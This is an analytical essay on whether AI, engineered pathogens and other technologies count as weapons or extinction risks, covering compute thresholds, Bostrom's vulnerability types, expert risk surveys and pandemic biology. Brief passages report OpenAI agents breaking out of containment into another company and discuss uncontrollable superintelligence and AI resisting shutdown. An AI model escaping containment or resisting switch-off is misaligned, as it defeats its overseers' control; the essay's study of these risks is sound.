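Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, want a definition of AI weaponisation because they think US policy has lacked one. Officials have instead relied on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The stated reason was the danger that AI would help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, but the threshold did not measure a model's ability to help with either.

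Gupta and Reddie argue that compute is a poor proxy for danger, even though officials can count chips and license their export. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than the Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A threshold aimed at the largest models would not cover the Ukrainian models or this dataset.

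Gupta and Reddie also think that controls on a proxy for harm are easy to bargain away. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and trained models. Within four months, under a new administration, it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think officials could drop the rules without showing that the harm had become less likely because nobody had specified what harm the rules were supposed to prevent.

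Under their own definition, an AI system is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or to give material help to anyone seeking such effects. It is also weaponised if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do any of these things. The intent condition separates a terrorist group from a toxicologist who asks the same questions. The capability condition is there because intent is hard to prove and proof often comes too late. A system that can design new pathogens would count as weaponised whatever its developer intended.

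The word "immediate" is meant to keep the second condition from covering everything. The harmful use must be possible now or after a trivial modification. A model that monitors crops does not qualify if engineers would have to retrain it substantially before it could find military targets. To decide such cases, Gupta and Reddie propose that a US standards body oversee practical tests in a secure facility independent of the companies. They criticise an existing set of test questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, because it mostly measures a model's knowledge. A model can answer questions about the ingredients of a chemical weapon without being able to work out how to make one.

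This definition improves on counting chips, but it departs from the treaties. Under the chemical convention, a toxic substance is not classed as a weapon if its holder has a peaceful purpose, but Gupta and Reddie's second condition makes no such exception. Miotti writes in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in 2026, can find and exploit critical flaws in every major operating system without human help. That capability would make it a weapon under this definition, even if its customers used it only to find and repair flaws. The definition does not class AI as a whole as a weapon, but it could include some of the industry's best-known products.

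It also has little to do with extinction. Software that guides a cheap drone would count as weaponised, and so would a system that mass-produces propaganda to incite violence, but neither could kill everyone. Gupta and Reddie were writing about war between states, where small systems matter a lot. Their case against compute thresholds is weaker for superintelligence, because the most capable general models have so far come from very large training runs. But compute is an imperfect proxy even there. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese firms trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export controls.

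### Dangers that nobody aims

In 1978 smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the building. She is the last person known to have died of smallpox. A year later anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet work violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the country had joined, while the Birmingham virus was part of a legitimate research project.

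Under the purpose rule, only the Soviet anthrax was a weapon. But both releases were accidents that better containment would have prevented. Calling the anthrax a weapon correctly identifies a breach of the treaty but doesn't explain the deaths. If anyone ever built a molecular replicator and it escaped control, that would be the same kind of accident.

Deterrence, bargaining and punishment have no effect on a virus and little on a careless technician. Secrecy, which is normal around weapons, can make accidents worse. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and the military's responsibility became public only after the Cold War. If governments put more of biology under the same secrecy, they might learn about the next leak later.

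A technology that sometimes does harm without an attacker can still be a weapon, just as a gun that goes off by accident is still a gun. The same pathogen could leak one year and be used deliberately the next. For pathogens, then, the possibility of accidents shows only that the label "weapon" leaves out part of the danger. The argument against the label is much stronger for an AI system that nobody could direct even if they wanted to.

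Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, bases his case for a ban on the claim that AI systems themselves, and not only the people who use them, are becoming threats. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. He cites as a recent warning a group of OpenAI agents that broke out of containment and into another company in the summer of 2026. Browne's contrast between nuclear weapons and superintelligence relies on the same idea that AI systems can themselves be threats.

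If this is right, the purpose rule would not work for superintelligence, because it depends on the holder's intentions and a superintelligence would not follow them. A hospital that built one to cure cancer would create the same danger as an army that built one to win a war. Miotti therefore wants governments to prohibit superintelligence itself, whoever builds it and for whatever reason. He does not want to prohibit AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* likewise accepts that many AI systems are benign. Since nobody could reverse the mistake of building a superintelligence, the ban has to come first. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

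He has also compared AI with tobacco, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, the notes to a podcast interview. Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, far more than any weapon now in use, and most of the world's states have joined a treaty to control it without having to class cigarettes as weapons.

Miotti's argument has a weak point in its definition of superintelligence. If the term means AI that no human can control, even AI companies could agree that nobody should build it, but they would say that their own systems will be controllable and so aren't covered. A regulator would have to decide whether a system was covered before it existed, using something measurable. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress uses compute as its measure. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman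 Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, it would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running. That threshold is a tenth of Biden's and is open to the same objection that Gupta and Reddie made to his.

### Bostrom's types of vulnerability

If "weapon" is the wrong category for some of these dangers, a better one would help. *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* (Rickli and Vllasi, 2025) describes a shift in security studies from threats, which usually come from an opponent, to risks, which can exist without one. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) offers a classification that fits this shift, because it sorts technologies by how they could bring down civilisation.

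Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, he argued, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law in secret, and no authority can reliably solve global cooperation problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

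| Type | Bostrom's example | How the damage comes about | Is a weapon involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | So many people have the means that a few of them use it | Yes |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors have good reasons to do enormous damage | Yes |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons | No |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden flaw, and people use it in good faith | No |

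For the first type, Bostrom imagined that a nuclear explosion required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Each bomb would destroy at most one city, but hundreds of people would build them. The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to pose the same threat. Bostrom thought most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device. But if those five people could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

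In the second case, the danger comes from an incentive to strike first. During the Cold War, submarines were so hard to find that neither superpower could destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. Bostrom asked what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track. Whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and because each side would have known that the other knew this, fear alone could have led one of them to start a war.

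His warming example involves no such decision. He supposed that the climate was several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is, so that temperatures rose by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or farmer would have caused the disaster or been able to prevent it.

Type 0 covers bad luck, such as a physics experiment that might turn ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroy the planet. Analysis suggests that the chance of this is negligible, but analysis can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom limited Type 0 to cases in which the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated. If they press on with a known risk because they fear a rival will get there first, the case belongs under Type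 2a.

That last distinction helps with AI. Miotti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing" its development. If they mean it, and carry on mainly because their competitors do, then a disaster from superintelligence would be type 2a, and the remedy is an agreement among competitors. If superintelligence proved deadly for a reason nobody suspected, it would be type 0, and an agreement to build it slowly and together might not help. An AI model that let anyone design a plague would be type 1, which calls for controlling who has access. AI therefore falls under at least three of Bostrom's types, which is a good reason not to class all of it under one.

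Bostrom's classification does not measure the risk of extinction, because it counts as devastation the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, leaving some 7 billion alive. Bostrom also left open whether there is a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that there is none.

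Avoiding the word "weapon" does not guarantee gentler policies either. Bostrom thought that to protect civilisation against type 1 dangers in general, states would need real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, which is far more intrusive than any arms inspection. People who object to the weapon label because it invites emergency powers would have similar reason to object to his alternative.

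### When possession alone is dangerous

Bostrom's example of a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery is also the best reply that supporters of the weapon label have to the purpose rule. All three items have many peaceful uses, so the rule would let everyone keep them until someone showed a hostile purpose, in most cases by setting off a bomb. In Bostrom's story, the authorities end up confiscating batteries and banning glass production, regardless of why people have them.

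Even holders who mean no harm can be dangerous if there are enough of them. Suppose that each laboratory working on a lethal contagious virus has a one in a thousand chance of a leak each year. The chance of at least one leak over twenty years is about 63% with fifty such laboratories and about 4% with two. The figures are invented, but the calculation does not depend on the laboratories' purposes, so a rule that considered only purpose would license all fifty despite the higher risk.

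The purpose rule also lets people disguise what they are doing. The encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists one drawback of a rule based on intent as blurring the line between defensive and offensive research. A state may keep a dangerous agent to test its vaccines, and that work can teach its scientists much of what they would need for an attack. The biological convention has no inspectors to tell the difference, and the Soviet Union ran its anthrax programme for years while it was a member.

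*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that some advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. A state might then endanger itself just by having a much better AI system than its rivals, even if its plans were peaceful, because the rivals could not risk trusting those plans.

So the reply succeeds against anyone who thinks only purpose matters, but it is less damaging to the treaties, which have never relied on purpose alone. The chemical convention places the agents it considers most dangerous in Schedule 1. Even for medical research, a state may produce them only in very small amounts, essentially at a single facility under strict OPCW supervision. The Trench calls these chemicals almost by definition single-purpose. States have gone further with smallpox, and since the 1980s have allowed only two laboratories,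 one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the live virus. They did this through the World Health Organization as a public health measure, without needing to decide whether the virus was a weapon.

Governments can also limit who possesses equipment. Bostrom suggested that, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, they could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order. He also proposed background checks for staff in some laboratories. A synthesiser would then be much like a strong radioactive source in a hospital, which the owner needs a licence to keep but nobody regards as a bomb. Gupta and Reddie's second condition would serve a similar purpose for AI if regulators treated it as a reason to require a licence for a model, without calling the model "weaponised".

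The reply is limited mainly by how many people have a good reason to possess the material or technology. Two laboratories can do whatever research the world still needs on live smallpox, so confining it to them does little harm. Synthetic DNA is useful to thousands of laboratories, though most of them could order it from a supplier. General AI models have hundreds of millions of users, and once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. A rule against possession is therefore easiest to defend for a few exceptionally dangerous pathogens and, if Miotti is right that nobody could control it, for superintelligence. For the rest of biology and AI, it would deprive many people who have done no harm of useful tools, and a purpose rule backed by licences for the riskier equipment would work better there.

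## The case that extinction has not been shown

The risk of a plague that could kill a tenth of humanity would be reason enough to license gene synthesisers and guard smallpox samples. Calling a technology a "weapon of human extinction" is a larger claim, and some people who accept the dangers doubt that anyone has established it. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) gives them considerable support in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the causes of extinction that academics take seriously, from asteroids to AI. He thought nuclear war and pandemics well worth preventing but found it unclear whether they could end the species.

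### Numerous, dispersed and adaptable

According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a cause of extinction has to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. It must also overcome people's efforts to understand and stop it. Most disasters would not meet all of these conditions. A disease that travels by air reaches Singapore long before it reaches a herding camp in Mongolia, and a failed rice harvest does not starve people who live on fish. RAND's researchers also started from the fact that people are numerous and widely dispersed when they studied whether AI could kill everyone.

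The historical record mostly supports the sceptics. Researchers once thought that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped out humanity, but newer evidence makes this unlikely. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, yet tens of millions of indigenous people live there today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to calculate that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year, or less than about one in 8,700 per century.

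ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats the researcher Baum's caution that this figure ignores how fragile modern society is. Early humans did not depend on electricity or on grain from another continent. Disasters can also coincide. For example, a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. Even so, he calls total extinction "a very high bar" for several threats combined.

Past survival is a poorer guide to weapons than to natural disasters, because nobody was hunting the survivors of the Toba eruption. Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a journalist's account of a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, reports a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He argued that people could not hide from a hostile AI because it could find them anywhere. He also thought humanity would get only one chance to build a friendly AI and could not learn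 from a failure. If he was right, neither living far apart nor adapting quickly would protect people. But no such AI existed, and his argument is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that it would have those powers.

### What a nuclear war would leave

Nuclear weapons make a better test because they exist in large numbers and scientists have studied their effects for decades. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts about 12,500 warheads, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The main danger to people far from the explosions is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests.

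In 2022 a team of climate scientists and food modellers published a leading estimate of the resulting famine. They simulated six wars that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They used a climate model to project changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and fed these into models of the main crops and ocean fishing. They then worked out how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year, once its stores had run out. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and, in their main estimate, that people would eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock.

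The largest simulated war, in which the United States and its allies fought Russia, involved 4,400 weapons. It made farmland almost 15°C colder at the worst point and cut the calories from the main crops by about 90% in the third and fourth years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the headline results of more than 5 billion deaths from that war and more than 2 billion from one between India and Pakistan.

These tolls fall well short of extinction. The simulation used the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. In the largest simulated war, 360 million people died in the attacks and 5.34 billion had no food by the end of the second year. Adding the two figures gives a death toll of 85% and leaves about a billion people alive, roughly as many as lived in 1800.

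The true number could be lower. The team left out several things that would save lives, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and food from seaweed, although they also left out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and their count stops at the end of the second year, before the worst harvests. Other modellers, Reisner and colleagues, expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* argues that nothing in physics or current technology would prevent humanity from growing enough food, and that the main obstacles are distribution and trade. However, a nuclear war is likely to wreck both.

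Survivors would probably be concentrated in the Southern Hemisphere. Nick Wilson and Matt Boyd compared 38 island countries on 13 factors and found five that could probably keep feeding themselves through an extreme nuclear winter: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands (University of Otago, 2023). They said there would "likely be pockets of survivors around the planet" even in the most severe case (Taipei Times, 2023). The famine modellers also found that Australia would do much better than most countries, though they expected hungry refugees to head there.

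Boyd and Wilson accept that losing ports, energy and manufacturing could be disastrous even where crops still grow. A farmer in Queensland might have wheat in the field but no diesel for the harvester. They still think extinction is unlikely, partly because the climate would deteriorate more in some places than in others. Australia and New Zealand have more than 30 million people between them, so conditions there would have to become much worse before human survival was in doubt.

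Bostrom left the question open in 2002. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would leave people much less able to deal with other threats. According to Reason, the speakers on nuclear weapons at Oxford agreed that neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism could wipe out humanity.

### A class that may have no members

There may be no weapons of human extinction at present. If the world's nuclear arsenals do not qualify, it is hard to name a weapon that does. Molecular manufacturing and superintelligence do not exist, and although dangerous pathogens do, nobody has shown that one could reach and kill almost everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh knew of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. For engineered diseases, he cited Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who thought extinction extremely unlikely but did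 not rule it out.

A class of weapons can be useful before any such weapon exists, as the class of radiological weapons was in 1948, provided people know what they are naming. Anyone proposing a class of extinction weapons has to explain how such a weapon would kill the last few million people, and few of the forecasts include an explanation.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects to forecasts of extinction by AI on the grounds that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, or it starts to resemble a religious one. The article contrasts such forecasts with Elon Musk's promises to send people to Mars, which anyone can test by checking whether he has a working spacecraft and a lander.

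Khlaaf is right that nobody can test in advance the prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years. But researchers can test some of the steps on the way, such as whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer or resist being switched off. The view that extinction is impossible is no easier to test, because each year of survival is also consistent with a 1% chance of extinction per year.

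Even if no weapon belongs in the class of extinction weapons today, future ones might. Despite his doubts about existing threats, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. Sceptics who cite his review against alarm about today's weapons have to accept this conclusion too.

### What forecasters have estimated

Since nobody can run the experiment, people on both sides turn to surveys of expert opinion. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at the Oxford conference for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. It is one of the few surveys that cover all three technologies separately. These are the median answers.

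| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
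| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 19%. Participants rated nanotechnology weapons, AI and engineered pandemics as more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, though the first two did not exist. They put the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction at a tenth of the chance that it would kill a billion people. For AI they gave the two outcomes equal chances, which suggests they thought an AI that killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone else.

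Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not state how many people had replied. The estimates are also hard to reconcile, because participants thought nanotechnology weapons more likely to cause extinction than all wars combined. That makes sense only if they expected much of the killing to happen outside war. The respondents had also chosen to attend a four-day conference on catastrophes that could kill billions, and some had presumably just heard two advocates of molecular manufacturing say to expect it within a couple of decades.

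The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more careful method in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the two groups' forecasts would converge.

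*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Their figures for a catastrophe were 20% and 9%. So the experts thought a catastrophe about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction six times as likely. Much of their disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone, a step that sceptics say nobody has demonstrated.

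By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Their records therefore do not show which group to believe. Even a better record on events three years away would be only slight evidence of being right about 2100.

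Surveys of AI researchers have larger samples, but their questions usually cover more than extinction. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, using several versions of the question. In one version they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. A researcher who expects people to survive but permanently lose control to machines could answer 50% and still think extinction unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% from a 2023 survey of AI researchers as "extinction risk", without mentioning disempowerment.

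Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of them answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The institute behind the tournament asked about AI again in late spring 2026. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives the estimated chance of a disaster in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. The median AI expert put it at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When the institute told them to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups roughly doubled their estimates. Extinction by AI would also count as such a disaster, so a consistent forecaster cannot consider it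 more likely than the disaster itself.

Some people inside the industry are far more worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is at least five times the chance that the median expert in the spring survey gave to a disaster by 2050 that most of humanity would survive. The survey came before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into another company, and some of the experts may have become more pessimistic since. But Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and he did not publish it with a calculation that others could check.

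### Why the numbers are weak evidence

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks every estimate of extinction faces at least one of three difficulties: the event is so rare that there is little data on it, it has no precedent, or it involves several interacting threats. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn each year. Nobody has a comparable record of technological species that destroyed themselves, and humans differ too much from other animals for the extinctions of other species to help. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that he also said nobody knows how to estimate it.

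Without data, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements may not be independent. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, including one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total is close to the 19% from the Oxford conference. But Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, so the estimates may agree only because colleagues influenced one another. Ord claimed only that his estimates were of the right order of magnitude.

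Estimates of the risk vary greatly with who is asked. The median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5%. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a question adapted from that survey, and the mean answer was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 prominent members of the existential-risk and AI-safety communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who attend an event on AI risk are more likely than others to expect extinction, and people who have spent a career building AI may be slow to believe that it is deadly. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, individual estimates range from under 0.01%, from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

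Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across different wordings. The Harvard organisers added the word "unimpeded" to their question, which may explain part of their high result. A commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI in time. If so, their low estimates depend on restrictions and are not a good argument against them.

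A tournament like the one in October 2022 can award prizes for good short-term forecasts, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Polls of the public do not solve this problem. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Their answers may help predict how they will vote, but most of them have no special knowledge of what AI can do.

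Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the further complaint that preoccupation with speculative disasters draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. This may be a fair criticism of priorities, but it does not affect whether the disasters are possible. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the leader of the researcher surveys, replies to critics that misunderstandings have made the surveys seem less robust than they are. Good methods can establish what AI researchers believe, but they do not give those researchers evidence about an event that has never happened.

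### Why they still count against certainty

Weak evidence is enough to undermine a claim of certainty. Anyone who is sure that extinction cannot happen has to explain why even the superforecasters, who were much less worried than the experts, put the chance at 1% after months of debate. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected 82 million deaths, which would justify a great deal of precaution.

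The same surveys conflict at least as much with views at the other extreme. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told Scripps News that he considers the death of literally everyone the most likely outcome. Three-quarters of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance of extinction at 25% or less, even with disempowerment included, though Soares may have an argument that others have missed.

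These surveys asked whether extinction *will* happen, but the label depends on whether a technology *could* kill everyone. The survey answers combine what a technology can do with the chance that somebody builds it and uses it or loses control of it. A participant at Oxford might have given an engineered pandemic 2% because a pathogen that could kill everyone is certainly possible but very unlikely to be released. Another might have given the same 2% because a release is quite likely but would almost never kill everyone. The first participant has described a weapon of human extinction, but the second has described one that would probably leave survivors. Deciding between these views requires looking at how each technology would kill people and what would stop it.

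## Could genetic technologies kill everyone?

The genetic dangers most often discussed as possible causes of extinction are an engineered plague, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and gene drives. Whether any of them could reach everyone depends largely on how it spreads. An engineered plague would have to pass from person to person, mirror bacteria might live in soil and water, and a gene drive moves only from parents to children.

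### Engineered pathogens

Disease seldom wipes out a species. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it contributed to 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that most recorded cases are amphibians, and the only mammal they mention is a rat on Christmas Island. The worst human losses they cite were among Native American peoples who were exposed to several European diseases at once without immunity. One people, the Western Abenaki, lost 98% of its population.

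Natural diseases are limited partly because a pathogen can spread only while its host is alive and meeting people. Suppose a sick person infects one other person every three days on average. If the illness lasts nine days, each case leads to three new cases and the outbreak grows. If it kills in two days, each case leads to fewer than one new case and the outbreak dies out.

A delay between infection and illness loosens this limit, because people who feel well go on working and travelling. But natural pathogens with a long delay often multiply slowly, which makes each contact less likely to pass on the disease. A slow disease also gives doctors more time to find a treatment. Evolution may also make a disease less deadly, since strains that leave people active for longer can infect more people and displace deadlier strains. Millett and Snyder-Beattie claim only that lethality and spread often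 trade off in this way.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie think biotechnology could remove some of the natural protection against human extinction from disease. No existing disease combines the worst known levels of contagiousness, lethality, resistance to treatment and geographical reach, but each of these occurs in some disease. Natural selection is unlikely to combine them, but a designer might. This is a reason for concern, but it does not show that one organism can have all these traits, since strengthening one may weaken another. An engineered pathogen would also keep evolving after release, possibly towards milder forms. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used histories that list eleven states with biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and found no evidence that any of these states had directly tried to make a weapon that could cause human extinction.

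To kill everyone, even a disease with all those traits would have to reach everyone. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND researchers studying how AI might cause extinction thought a nearly 100% lethal engineered disease was possible, but that infecting every isolated group fast enough would be the hard part. Suppose a thousand communities are remote enough to have some chance of escape, and the disease has a 99% chance of reaching each one. About ten would escape on average, and the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. This calculation assumes the disease reaches each community independently, so it understates the chance that none escape if the same supply ship visits many of them.

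Quarantine can work even for places with regular visitors. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept arriving ships away from the population, and the territory recorded no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while about a fifth of the people in nearby Western Samoa died. But people have to know there is a disease to keep out. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes Gopal and colleagues' "stealth" scenario, in which a disease without early symptoms infects most of humanity before it makes anyone ill. In their "wildfire" scenario, epidemics interrupt food, water, power and policing. Gopal and colleagues present both as ways civilisation could collapse, which is a weaker claim than human extinction.

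Countermeasures also need to protect far fewer people to prevent extinction than to meet ordinary public health goals. A vaccine that reached only 1% of humanity would be a failure by normal standards, but it could protect 82 million people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think better diagnosis, vaccines and treatment could cut the risk of extinction by many orders of magnitude. Advances that made pathogens easier to build could raise the risk.

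Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried to calculate the risk from historical data. One calculation started from an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in certain American research at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include research elsewhere. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation.

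Their other calculations relied on a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks are less likely. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. They extended this pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, and assumed that one in ten of those would lead to extinction. They used a similar method for wars.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance per century |
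|---|---|
| Ord's judgement (includes permanent loss of human potential) | 1 in 30 |
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 (extinction by 2100) | 1 in 50 |
| Pattern of terrorist attacks | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Pattern of wars | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 625,000 |

The highest figure is about 20,000 times the lowest, and the low figures are not much firmer than the high ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and the one in ten is also an assumption. Both are guesses about the disputed point, which is how likely a terrible epidemic is to kill everyone. The data also come from a time when very few people could alter a pathogen, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that their models leave out the main source of future risk.

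People who estimate the risk by judgement agree at least that engineered pandemics are far more dangerous than natural ones. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of several catastrophic risks, reports that Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at 0.01%, about a three-hundredth of his figure for engineered ones. In the Oxford survey, the risk from engineered pandemics was 40 times that from natural ones.

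### Mirror life

An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect. Mirror bacteria might not, because they could live outside the body.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" nucleotides. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because all the molecules would have to be reversed at once.

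In December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for nobody to create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They also published a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had spent years hoping to make mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. This makes their warning more credible than one from lifelong opponents of the research, although it does not make the biology any more certain.

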